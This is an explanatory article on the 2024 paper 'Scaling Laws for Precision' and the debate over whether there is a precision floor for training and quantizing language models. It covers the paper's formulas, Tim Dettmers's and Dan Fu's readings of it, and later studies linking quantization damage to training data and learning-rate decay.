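# "Scaling Laws for Precision" (Kumar et al., 2024) and the debate over a precision floor

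## Bits, quantization and the scaling law that the paper extends

The precision of a language model is the number of bits a computer uses to store or multiply each number in it. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to train and run but usually reduces its quality. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) gives formulas that predict this loss of quality. One of its results, that training is most efficient at about 7 to 8 bits, contributed to a debate over whether there is a precision floor, a bit width below which a further cut harms quality more than the saved compute is worth.

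A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training and keeps. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes afresh from each piece of text. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model's task is to predict the next token.

### Why fewer bits count as more compute

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and a chip can do more multiplications per second when the numbers have fewer bits. NVIDIA's datasheet for its H100 chip lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and twice that, 3,958 trillion, in FP8, an 8-bit format. Kumar and colleagues caution that the real gain from halving the bits is usually less than twofold, because other parts of the system take time too.

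When a finished model runs for a few users at once, the bottleneck is fetching weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. The chip must fetch every weight for each new token. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The H100 reads at most 3.35 terabytes per second, so fetching the weights alone takes almost 5 milliseconds per token. At 4 bits per weight, it takes about 1.2 milliseconds.

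Developers have achieved these gains one halving at a time. *FP8-LM* (2023), a paper on 8-bit training, reports that the industry had moved from 32 bits to 16 and was starting on 8. *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, covers 272 notable models whose training format the group could identify. It found that two 16-bit formats, FP16 and later BF16, each took about three years to reach half of new models. In May 2025 Epoch AI described FP8 as only emerging, and extrapolated that it might become standard around 2028. Four months later, NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) already called 8-bit training "widely adopted". The same report lists 4-bit multiplication on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips at four to six times the BF16 rate. The hardware for another halving therefore exists, but researchers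 still dispute how much that halving reduces model quality.

### Rounding five numbers

Quantization means rounding a model's numbers to a format with fewer bits. Take five weights: 0.12, −0.31, 0.48, 0.07 and −0.70. A signed 4-bit integer can hold only the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so the weights need a scale factor $s$ to bring them into that range. The usual choice makes the largest weight land on the end of the range:

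$$s = \frac{\max|x|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{x} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)$$

where $b$ is the number of bits and $\hat{x}$ is the value that comes back after rounding. Here $s$ is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. The computer stores the integers 1, −3, 5, 1 and −7, plus the one shared scale factor, and multiplies them back when it needs the weights. The result is close to the original, except that 0.12 and 0.07 have both become 0.10 and nothing can now tell them apart.

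Floating-point numbers are closer together near zero and further apart away from it, unlike integers, which are evenly spaced. This is because a floating-point format divides its bits between a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent gives a power of two, so its bits determine the range, while the mantissa bits determine how many values lie between one power of two and the next. The common 4-bit float, FP4, has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, which gives the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. If the scale factor maps 0.70 to 6, the two small weights stay distinct, but −0.31 falls in a wider gap and is rounded to −0.35.

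| Original weight | 4-bit integer | 4-bit float | 4-bit integer, last weight −7.00 | 4-bit float, last weight −7.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −7.00 | −7.00 |

The two right-hand columns show what happens when the last weight is ten times larger. The scale factor and the grid steps also grow tenfold, and the integer format rounds the other four weights to zero. The float format keeps two of them nonzero, but with large errors. More bits reduce the damage. An 8-bit integer grid has 127 steps on the positive side instead of 7, and even with the outlier the four small weights come back as 0.11, −0.33, 0.50 and 0.06.

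Such outliers are common in language models, especially in activations. Consistent with the table, *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) found that 8-bit integers were more accurate than 8-bit floats on most well-behaved layers, but that floats could do better on layers with significant outliers. Training mostly uses floats. An 8-bit float can still trade fineness for range, and *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends four exponent bits and three mantissa bits for weights and activations, but five and two for gradients, which training uses to work out how to change each weight. Sharing each scale factor among fewer numbers also helps, because an outlier then reduces the precision of fewer other numbers. Block scaling, which the newest 4-bit formats rely on, does this with groups of 16 or 32.

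### What to round, and when

The easiest option is post-training quantization (PTQ), in which a developer rounds the weights of a finished model without training it further. The model then needs less memory and produces tokens faster, but PTQ doesn't reduce the cost of training. Rounding also increases the model's prediction error, and researchers call this increase degradation.

If the degradation is too large, the developer can use quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounding. This doesn't save compute during training, because a graphics chip needs both inputs of a matrix multiplication in the same precision. The activations are still in 16 bits, so the multiplication is too. The saving comes after training, when the model can run on weights of very few bits with little loss in quality.

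Low-precision training rounds everything that enters the large multiplications: weights, activations, and the attention computation, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. For attention, Kumar and colleagues often measure the stored part, called the key-value (KV) cache. Because both inputs to each multiplication have few bits, a chip with circuits for that format can do the multiplication itself in low precision. Of the three methods, only this one reduces the cost of training. A floor for low-precision training would therefore limit how cheap training can get, while a floor for PTQ would limit how cheap a finished model is to run. There is no reason to expect the two floors to be at the same bit width.

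### The Chinchilla law and overtraining

To say what a bit is worth, one needs a measure of quality and a rule for what else could buy it. The usual measure is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token; lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their final losses with a formula that researchers know as the Chinchilla law, after the model that tested it:

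$$L(N, D) = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are positive fitted constants. $E$ is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The first term is the penalty for finite model size, and the second is the penalty for finite training data.

Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. For a given budget, the loss is lowest when $\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B D^{-\beta}$. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio $D/N$ is the same for every budget. The exponents are close, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, so the best ratio is nearly constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea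 with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size and trained with the same compute.

Developers now routinely ignore this ratio. Llama-3-8B (Meta, 2024) has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a $D/N$ of about 2,000. Meta estimated the compute-optimal amount at around 200 billion tokens. Such a model is overtrained, meaning that a larger model trained with the same compute would have reached a lower loss. Overtraining can still be a reasonable choice, because the 20-to-1 rule accounts only for training compute.

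The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla's size and data and 1.95 for Llama-3-8B's. Training the smaller model takes about a fifth more compute. But running a model takes about $2N$ operations per token, so the smaller one needs roughly a ninth as much compute for each token. (The fitted constants vary with the data and the architecture, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off and don't compare the actual models.) *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates how best to balance model size against training data for a given amount of use. For a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer cuts total compute by 17%. The team also trained 47 models to test whether longer training keeps helping. The loss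 of their smallest model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although more slowly than a law fitted at ordinary ratios would predict.

Overtraining has since become the norm. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues gathered the number of training tokens per parameter for 257 base models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026). Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 from 10 to 100 billion. Developers overtrain small models to keep running costs low, and rounding the weights is the other standard way to do this, so the same models tend to be both overtrained and rounded.

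### The paper and its experiments

The Chinchilla law does not account for precision because Hoffmann and colleagues ran all their experiments in 16 bits. Tanishq Kumar of Harvard and Zachary Ankner of MIT and the company Databricks, who contributed equally, set out to add precision to the law with seven co-authors from Harvard, Stanford, Databricks and Carnegie Mellon. They released *Scaling Laws for Precision* in November 2024, and the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it for an oral presentation in 2025.

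Kumar and colleagues drew their evidence from 465 training runs, using models of 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters and between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens of web text from the open dataset Dolma. They launched more than 20 runs for each combination of model size and amount of data, setting the weights, activations and KV cache to widths from 3 to 12 bits, alone or in combination, with 16-bit runs for comparison. They then rounded the finished models to several widths and measured the loss again. The fits use integer rounding, which is simpler to analyse because every extra bit has the same function. They checked the predictions by training some larger models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, in floating-point formats.

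These models are very small by the standards of 2024, let alone now. The team used small models because larger ones would have taken too much compute to train at nearly 1,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio at which the effects of overtraining are visible. That is still half the ratio of Llama-3-8B, and the model trained at it is less than a hundredth of Llama-3-8B's size.

The low precision was also simulated. The H100 chips rounded each number to the coarse grid and then multiplied in a higher precision, so the runs measure how rounding affects the loss but not how much time low precision would save. The runs rounded numbers only in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and not in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. This kept the comparison between quantization-aware and low-precision training fair. A production run in low precision would round the backward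 pass too, and the fitted laws do not account for any harm from that.

What Kumar and colleagues fitted to these runs is the Chinchilla law with two changes:

$$L = A N_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + E + \delta_{\mathrm{PTQ}}$$

The new last term, $\delta_{\mathrm{PTQ}}$, is the degradation from rounding a finished model. In the paper's data it grew with the amount of training, which matters to anyone who overtrains a model and then quantizes it. $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$, the effective parameter count, replaces $N$ and is the size of the high-precision model that would reach the same loss. It lets a developer weigh training a larger model in fewer bits against training a smaller one in more bits on the same compute budget.

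## The case for a floor at 7 to 8 bits, and how Tim Dettmers read it

To make that choice, the developer has to know how fast $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ falls as bits are removed. Kumar and colleagues first measured this for the weights. They trained a grid of models that differed in size and in bits per weight, holding the data at 13 billion tokens and keeping the activations and KV cache in high precision. A smaller model with more bits per weight could reach the same loss as a larger one with fewer. The tradeoff fit a saturating exponential well. Each extra bit removes a constant share of the remaining shortfall in $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$, so each adds less than the one before, and the last few add almost nothing.

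Activations and the KV cache gave curves of the same shape. When several parts were in low precision at once, the losses of effective size multiplied. Constants fitted by varying one part at a time predicted the results about as well as constants fitted to the mixed runs, which suggests that the three effects are roughly independent. For low-precision training, where all three parts have the same number of bits $P$, the law is

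$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = N f(P), \qquad f(P) = \left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma_w + n_w}\right)\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma_a + n_a}\right)\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma_{kv} + n_{kv}}\right)$$

Each $\gamma$ sets how slowly that part of the model recovers as bits are added, and each $n$ shifts its curve to the left or right. The paper's main text omits the offsets $n$ to keep the notation short, but the fits include them. The paper lists the constants and not the values of $f$, which follow from putting the constants into the formula:

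| Bits | Weights | Activations | KV cache | $f(P)$ | $f(P)/P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.085 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.102 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.106 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.103 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.062 |

Under this law, a model with 1 billion parameters trained in 4 bits performs as well as one with 190 million parameters trained in high precision. Most of this reduction in effective size comes from the lower precision of the activations.

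### Why the budget drops out

Hoffmann and colleagues counted $6ND$ operations, all in 16 bits. Kumar and colleagues assume that the price of an operation is proportional to its bits, which gives a training cost of

$$C = \tfrac{6}{16} N D P$$

Suppose a developer has a budget $C$ and has settled on some effective size $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$. The number of tokens the budget will buy is then

$$D = \frac{16\,C}{6\,N_{\mathrm{eff}}} \cdot \frac{f(P)}{P}$$

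More tokens mean a lower loss, so for any effective size, the best precision is the one that maximizes $f(P)/P$. The budget does not change this precision, because $C$ only multiplies the expression and does not move its peak. The compute-optimal precision therefore stays the same as models grow.

With the fitted constants, the peak is at about 7.0 bits. The peak is flat, and the values at 6 and 8 bits are both within 4% of the maximum. Kumar and colleagues give the optimum as 7 to 8 bits.

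The ratio can also be used to compare compute budgets. Matching a model trained in 8 bits would take about 1.7 times the compute in 16 bits, while matching one trained in 4 bits would take only 0.77 times as much. So if the law is right, 16-bit training wastes compute and 4-bit training wastes more. An operation in 4 bits uses half as much compute as one in 8, so 4-bit training is more efficient only if $f(4)$ is above about 0.41, half of $f(8)$, but the fitted value is 0.19.

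Hardware comes close to halving training time when precision drops from 8 bits to 4. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* lists 4-bit training of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.9 times the speed of FP8, which would raise the required share from 50% to 53%. Whether 4-bit training is worthwhile therefore depends almost entirely on how much quality is lost.

The fitted exponents predict that the part of the loss that more training could remove would be only about a fifth larger after 4-bit training than after 8-bit training with the same compute. A developer who had to use 4 bits could limit the damage by training a larger model on slightly less data. The best 4-bit run has about 4.6 times as many parameters as the best 16-bit run with the same compute, and uses 12% fewer tokens.

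### How far the number depends on the fit

If one drops the offsets and uses the simplified formula from the paper's main text, with the average of the three $\gamma$ values, the peak moves from 7 bits to about 3.7. The difference comes mostly from the activations. Their offset shifts the curve by 3.1 bits, so activations with fewer bits than that contribute nothing in the fitted formula. This is consistent with the runs that used 3-bit activations or a 3-bit KV cache, which were unstable and often diverged. But Kumar and colleagues excluded those runs from the fit because of that instability, so the activation curve has no data below 4 bits, and the case against 4-bit training rests on the edge of the fitted range.

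The activations were also scaled more coarsely than the weights. In the main experiments, each channel of the weights (a row or column of the matrix) had its own scale factor, while each whole tensor of activations had only one. As the five-number example showed, one outlier then coarsens the grid for every other number that shares its scale. To check how much of the difference in sensitivity this explained, Kumar and colleagues trained models with both kinds of scaling for both weights and activations. Finer scaling helped, but activations were still more sensitive than weights scaled equally finely. Even with one scale per channel, they were almost as hard to round as weights with one scale per tensor.

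By a rough calculation, the optimum would fall to about 6 bits if activations were as robust as the weights in the table. $f(P)/P$ would then be nearly the same at 4 bits (0.100) as at 8 bits (0.108). No run in the paper shows that activations can be made this robust, but block scaling is an attempt to do so.

Kumar and colleagues tested the predictions on models they had not used for the fit. They trained models of 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters on matched compute budgets, in floating-point formats from FP4 to FP32. The lowest losses were again near 7 to 8 bits. Floating-point models did slightly better than the integer law predicted at every width, and the gap was clearer at 4 bits. These results support the general shape of the curve, including the finding that 16 bits is wasteful, more than they support any exact figure for 4 bits.

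The choice of 4-bit floating-point format also matters. In a separate set of 140 runs that rounded only the weights, the 4-bit format had three exponent bits and no mantissa bit. Apart from zero, it could represent only powers of two, so it lacked values such as 1.5 and 3, which the common FP4 format includes. The effective-parameter formula still fitted these runs well, with a weight $\gamma$ of 2.81, close to the integer value of 2.67.

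The claim that the optimum is the same for every budget has a different weak point. It depends on the form of the law, which treats low precision as a loss of parameters. (Treating it as a loss of training tokens would lead to the same conclusion, since $N$ and $D$ enter the cost in the same way.) If rounding instead added a fixed amount to the loss, whatever the size of the model, that amount would dominate as budgets grew and the other terms shrank, and the best precision would rise with compute. Kumar and colleagues tried an additive form. On held-out runs it explained 71% of the variance, against 82% for effective parameters, though it had one fewer fitted constant. A version with both effective parameters and effective data reached 84%, but they preferred the simpler law because it was easier to interpret. The evidence favours their form, but the range of model sizes tested is too narrow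 to settle what happens at a thousand times the scale.

Kumar et al. acknowledge most of these limitations. They call the trends "suggestive rather than prescriptive" in their conclusion, and warn in the appendix that the constants are unlikely to carry over to other architectures and datasets. They used one architecture, although low-precision training often involves architectural changes that can close much of the gap with full precision. They measured only loss, not performance on tasks. Leaving the backward pass unrounded makes low precision look better than it would otherwise, while the coarse scaling of activations makes it look worse.

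### Fixing the size in advance

Everything so far assumes that the developer can make up for fewer bits with more parameters. Often the model's size is fixed in advance. A company that releases a family of models may want one with 8 billion parameters, so it can choose only the amount of data and the precision.

The result then changes. Rounding leaves a shortfall that shrinks exponentially with each added bit, while the penalty for finite data shrinks only as a power of the compute. As the budget grows, the developer should spend most of it on tokens but also add bits now and then, to keep the rounding shortfall from becoming the larger of the two. For large budgets, the best precision grows as

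$$P^* \approx \beta\,\gamma \ln C$$

Since $N$ is constant, the best training precision rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues conclude that heavily overtrained models, such as Llama-3, may need higher training precision. With the paper's constants and 15 trillion tokens, the law gives a best width of about 8 bits for the 405-billion-parameter model, 10 to 11 for the 70-billion model, and 13 to 14 for the 8-billion model. These are long extrapolations from models of at most 220 million parameters, so the ordering, in which the smallest model needs the most bits, is more trustworthy than the numbers.

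The best precision rises with data because the parameter count is fixed. The paper mentions only in a footnote that a developer could instead fix the compute needed to run the model. Developers overtrain small models to reduce this compute, which depends on $N$ times $P$, not on $N$ alone. A model with twice the parameters in 8 bits takes the same compute to train on the same data, and to run, as the original in 16 bits, but its effective size is about 1.7 times as large. With $NP$ held constant, the best precision is again the one that maximizes $f(P)/P$, regardless of training length. The developer can therefore stay at 7 to 8 bits, given chips that can run the model in its training precision.

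### Dettmers's reading

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, had built some of the most widely used quantization software, and Kumar and colleagues thank him for comments on the paper. In November 2024 he posted a thread on X calling it "the most important paper in a long time", the news site The Decoder reported, and said it showed the field reaching the limits of quantization. He thought the approaching limits of efficient methods such as 8-bit training, together with physical constraints, made a "perfect storm" for the end of scaling. He saw few remaining sources of efficiency: larger data centres, specialized models and knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

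The paper bases the claim about 8-bit training on its fixed-size result. If a developer keeps the parameter count fixed, more training data calls for more precision, and the effect is strongest for small models. The Decoder's summary says 8-bit training reaches its limits especially for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters, but under the fixed-size law, that is the Llama model for which 8 bits is about right.

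The broader claim that the field is reaching the limits of quantization draws on the 7-to-8-bit optimum, and the case against going as low as 4 bits relies on the part of the fit with the least data. Kumar and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the race to lower precision "may have to stop before going below 4-bits", because models would have to become more than four times larger to compensate. Developers also had not used up the gains the paper predicted. Meta had trained Llama-3 in BF16, and by the paper's law, moving to 8 bits would have had the same benefit as two-thirds more compute.

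Dettmers's forecast of an end to scaling goes beyond the paper, which has no data on chip manufacturing, power or construction. He told The Decoder's readers that he relied so heavily on the result because efficiency researchers had suspected such a trend without hard evidence, and because a scaling law confirmed by further experiments "is as robust evidence as you can get". That is a fair description of a law confirmed at the scale where it will be used, but this one had been confirmed only up to 1.7 billion parameters.

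Dettmers had reached a similar view before the paper appeared. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he recalls leaving quantization research in August 2024, partly because it was hitting diminishing returns. The paper gave a formula for something he already suspected as a specialist, which may be why he read it so much more boldly than Kumar et al. did.

### One-off gains

In December 2025 Dettmers made a broader argument in an essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He later said an AI model had produced over 95% of the text from his dictation, so the exact wording deserves less weight than the argument. He argues that graphics chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, faster memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He says linear progress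 in AI takes exponentially growing resources, which improving chips used to supply. Without those improvements, costs grow exponentially, leaving "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

The argument that lower precision offers only one-off gains holds even without a floor at 7 or 8 bits. Going from 32 bits to 1 takes only five halvings, and the first three reach 4 bits. Even if the last two didn't reduce quality, they would cut compute by at most a factor of four, assuming compute scales linearly with bit width. The floor determines how many of these halvings are usable, but their number is limited in any case. The argument can't rule out other sources of gains taking over. The essay also counts 4-bit arithmetic among the gains already made, without distinguishing inference from training. In training, that gain had not yet been achieved and might not have been possible.

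Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who also leads work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chips) at Together AI, took up this point in a reply. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarizes his case, leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running models often uses less than 10%. Fu expects better software to recover much of this and names FP4 training as one of the innovations still to come. He adds that models lag behind hardware, since those in use at the time had been trained on older chips rather than on the newest clusters of 100,000 or more.

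The 20% utilization figure is good evidence against the claim that computing has hit a wall. It is weaker evidence against a precision floor, because utilization doesn't measure how much quality a model loses in 4 bits. Higher utilization is also a one-off gain in Dettmers's sense, since it can rise at most fivefold from 20%. The gains from higher utilization and lower precision also overlap. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data benefits less from faster multiplication, although numbers with fewer bits also take less time to move.

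When Dettmers and Fu met in January 2026 for The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers based his case on physical constraints, such as the need to move data to and from memory, and Fu based his on unused capacity. Neither position depends on the 7-to-8-bit result. Fu's hope for FP4 training, though, does depend on whether $f(4)$ is really as low as 0.19, and only training runs in 4 bits can settle that.

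Dettmers has kept lowering the precision of trained models. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, reports that his university lab runs a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters at 1.5 bits per weight and 450 tokens per second, with "high-quality output", though the post gives no benchmark scores. This suggests that, for running models, the limits of quantization were further off in November 2024 than his thread implied. It has no bearing on a floor for training, because only the stored weights are at 1.5 bits.

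## Does more training data make a finished model harder to quantize?

How far a developer can round a finished model depends on the last term of the law, $\delta_{\mathrm{PTQ}}$, the degradation. To measure it, Kumar and colleagues took the models they had trained in BF16 and rounded the weights with GPTQ, a widely used method that rounds a layer's weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error. Degradation rose with the amount of training data at every model size. For the same amount of data, larger models lost less. One formula explained 97% of the variation:

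$$\delta_{\mathrm{PTQ}} = C_T\,\frac{D^{0.51}}{N^{0.34}}\,e^{-P/0.59}$$

$P$ is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and $C_T$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the training data raises the degradation by 42%, doubling the parameters lowers it by 21%, and removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4. A second advanced method called AWQ and plain rounding to the nearest value showed the same pattern with slightly different constants. Kumar and colleagues' intuition is that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so the same rounding error destroys more of it.

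### When extra training makes the quantized model worse

More data lowers the loss before rounding but increases the degradation. The benefit of each added token shrinks as training goes on, so at some point the harm overtakes it. Setting the two rates of change equal gives the critical data size:

$$D_{\mathrm{crit}} = \left(\frac{\beta B\, N^{\gamma_N}\, e^{P/\gamma}}{\gamma_D\, C_T}\right)^{1/(\gamma_D+\beta)}$$

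Here $\gamma_D$, $\gamma_N$ and $\gamma$ are the 0.51, 0.34 and 0.59 from the previous formula, and $B$ and $\beta$ come from the Chinchilla law. Since $\beta$ is 0.50, almost the same as $\gamma_D$, the turning point comes when the degradation is about as large as the loss that more data could still remove. In the experiments, the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, passed this point when rounded to very few bits, and further training made it worse.

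Each extra bit raises the critical size about 5.4-fold. Kumar and colleagues write that at 8 bits, it would take "a truly unreasonable amount of data" for longer training to do harm. In models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, they find that the effect starts to matter at around 5 bits and dominates below that. The result is a reason for caution about rounding weights to 3 or 4 bits, but not to 8.

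It also applies only to models trained in high precision. Rounding during training acts as noise that the model learns to tolerate, so later rounding does less damage. A competing effect is that low precision reduces the effective parameter count, and smaller models degrade more. In the experiments the first effect was larger. For models trained with weights at $P_w$ bits, the law uses $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ in place of $N$ and has one more factor:

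$$1 - e^{-C_w (P_w - P)}$$

This factor is zero when the model runs in the precision it was trained in, but it rises quickly towards 1 once the two precisions differ. Training in 8 bits therefore does little to protect a model if its developer later quantizes it to 4 bits.

### A second law with the same shape

Later in November 2024, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion from much larger models. They quantized more than 1,500 checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, chiefly from Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints from throughout training. The Pythia models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the checkpoints had seen up to 206 billion tokens. After rounding them to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ, Ouyang and colleagues fitted

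$$\delta_{\mathrm{PTQ}} = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits, this gives a rise in loss of 0.10 at 1 trillion tokens and 1.1 at 100 trillion. On average, the first rise cuts the probability the model gives the correct next token by about a tenth, and the second cuts it by about two thirds. Ouyang and colleagues expected models trained on up to 100 trillion tokens in 2025 or 2026, and concluded that low-bit quantization might not work well for them.

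The two laws can be compared on a model of the size and training length of Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

| Bits after rounding | Degradation, Kumar and colleagues | Degradation, Ouyang and colleagues | Critical data size, Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 36 billion tokens |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 200 billion |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 1.1 trillion |
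| 8 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 170 trillion |

The agreement at 3 and 4 bits is striking because the two teams used different models and data. At 8 bits the laws differ almost twentyfold, because the predicted harm falls exponentially with the number of bits in one and as a power of it in the other, but both predict little harm. All these figures are extrapolations. The first law predicts that a 4-bit Llama-3-8B would have been better if Meta had stopped training after about 200 billion tokens, but it is based on models less than a thirtieth of that size. The second law is based on larger models and longer training, but its checkpoints were still trained on less than a seventieth of Llama-3-8B's tokens. Ouyang and colleagues also needed new constants to fit it to Llama and Qwen models.

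Their explanation is based on how much the weights change during training. Early on, the weights change a lot between checkpoints, so a working model must tolerate shifts of that size. Late in training, they often change only in the third or fourth decimal place, so rounding pushes them well outside the range they have recently covered.

### Data or the learning rate?

A falling learning rate, as well as more data, can make weights settle. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run because smaller steps let the model reach a lower loss. In the Pythia runs, it fell along a cosine curve to about 30% of its peak by the last checkpoint in the fit, so the checkpoints with the most data also had the smallest steps.

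Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that this learning-rate decay is the main cause. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its developers held the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. The 4-bit error rose early in training, stayed nearly flat over about 10 trillion tokens, and jumped when the rate fell. Accuracy on 12 benchmarks after 3-bit rounding followed a similar pattern. In the OLMo 2 models, the error rose slowly during a long, gradual cosine decay and sharply during a short, steep one.

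Two model families were less regular. Amber's 4-bit error rose sharply after a brief disturbance in training, and Apertus had large, erratic errors from the start. Even in these families, the error grew as the learning rate decayed.

SmolLM3 alone isn't enough to answer the question, because its learning rate decayed only once. If the developers had lowered the rate after 1 trillion tokens, the jump might have been smaller. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this on a model with 160 million parameters. They trained it at a constant rate, branched off at several points between roughly 10 and 100 billion tokens, and lowered the rate in each branch. The finished models all had similar 4-bit errors, although some were trained on many times more data than others.

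They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment on models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Under a cosine learning-rate schedule, degradation from quantization grew with training data, as in the original. With a constant learning rate and a late decay, it grew more slowly in the 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in the 160-million-parameter model.

Every model in the original experiment had completed its learning-rate decay, unlike the Pythia checkpoints. But a longer cosine run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the amount of data and the schedule still vary together. Kumar and colleagues had also tried a linear decay on their 30-million-parameter model and found that degradation grew in the same way. This check doesn't separate the effects of data and schedule, because a linear schedule also lowers the learning rate over most of the run.

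### Why small steps make a model fragile

Both sides suspect that the link is curvature. Near the end of training the loss is close to a minimum, so its slope is almost zero. If rounding shifts the weights by a small vector $\Delta$, the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The same rounding error costs more in a narrow valley than in a wide one.

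The learning rate limits how narrow the valley can be. In the simplest case, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the other side. Lowering the rate lets the model descend into narrower valleys, where the loss is lower but rounding does more harm. In their 160-million-parameter runs, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the sum of the curvatures in all directions was stable while the learning rate was constant and surged when the rate fell. The quantization error closely followed the same pattern. Rounding also did less harm to models trained at higher rates, even though it moved their weights further.

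Kumar and colleagues had also suggested, in an appendix marked as speculative, that curvature might keep rising during long training runs. The disagreement is therefore about what causes it to rise.

Training also builds some protection against rounding, so more training doesn't simply make a model more fragile. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer et al., 2026) found that rounding errors build up rapidly from layer to layer in an untrained model, but much less in a trained one. During pretraining, the model develops a tendency for each layer's new error to oppose the error it receives from the layers below.

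### Wider valleys

If curvature is the problem, developers can reduce it without training on less data. The easiest option is a higher learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared two peak rates that gave a similar loss before rounding, and the higher rate gave a better model after rounding. Increasing weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also helped, but by less.

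Another option is to average several recent checkpoints, which cancels much of the random movement between them without shrinking the steps. In a 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant rate, the average was worse than a decayed model at full precision but better than all the decayed models at 3 bits. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage at 1.3 billion parameters. Its averaged model had a lower error than two decay schedules over 4-, 3- and 2-bit rounding combined, with the largest gain at 2 bits. Averaging also pulls the model back towards older, less trained weights. In the paper's experiments on a smaller model, weighting all checkpoints equally worked better at 2 bits, while favouring recent ones worked better at 4 bits.

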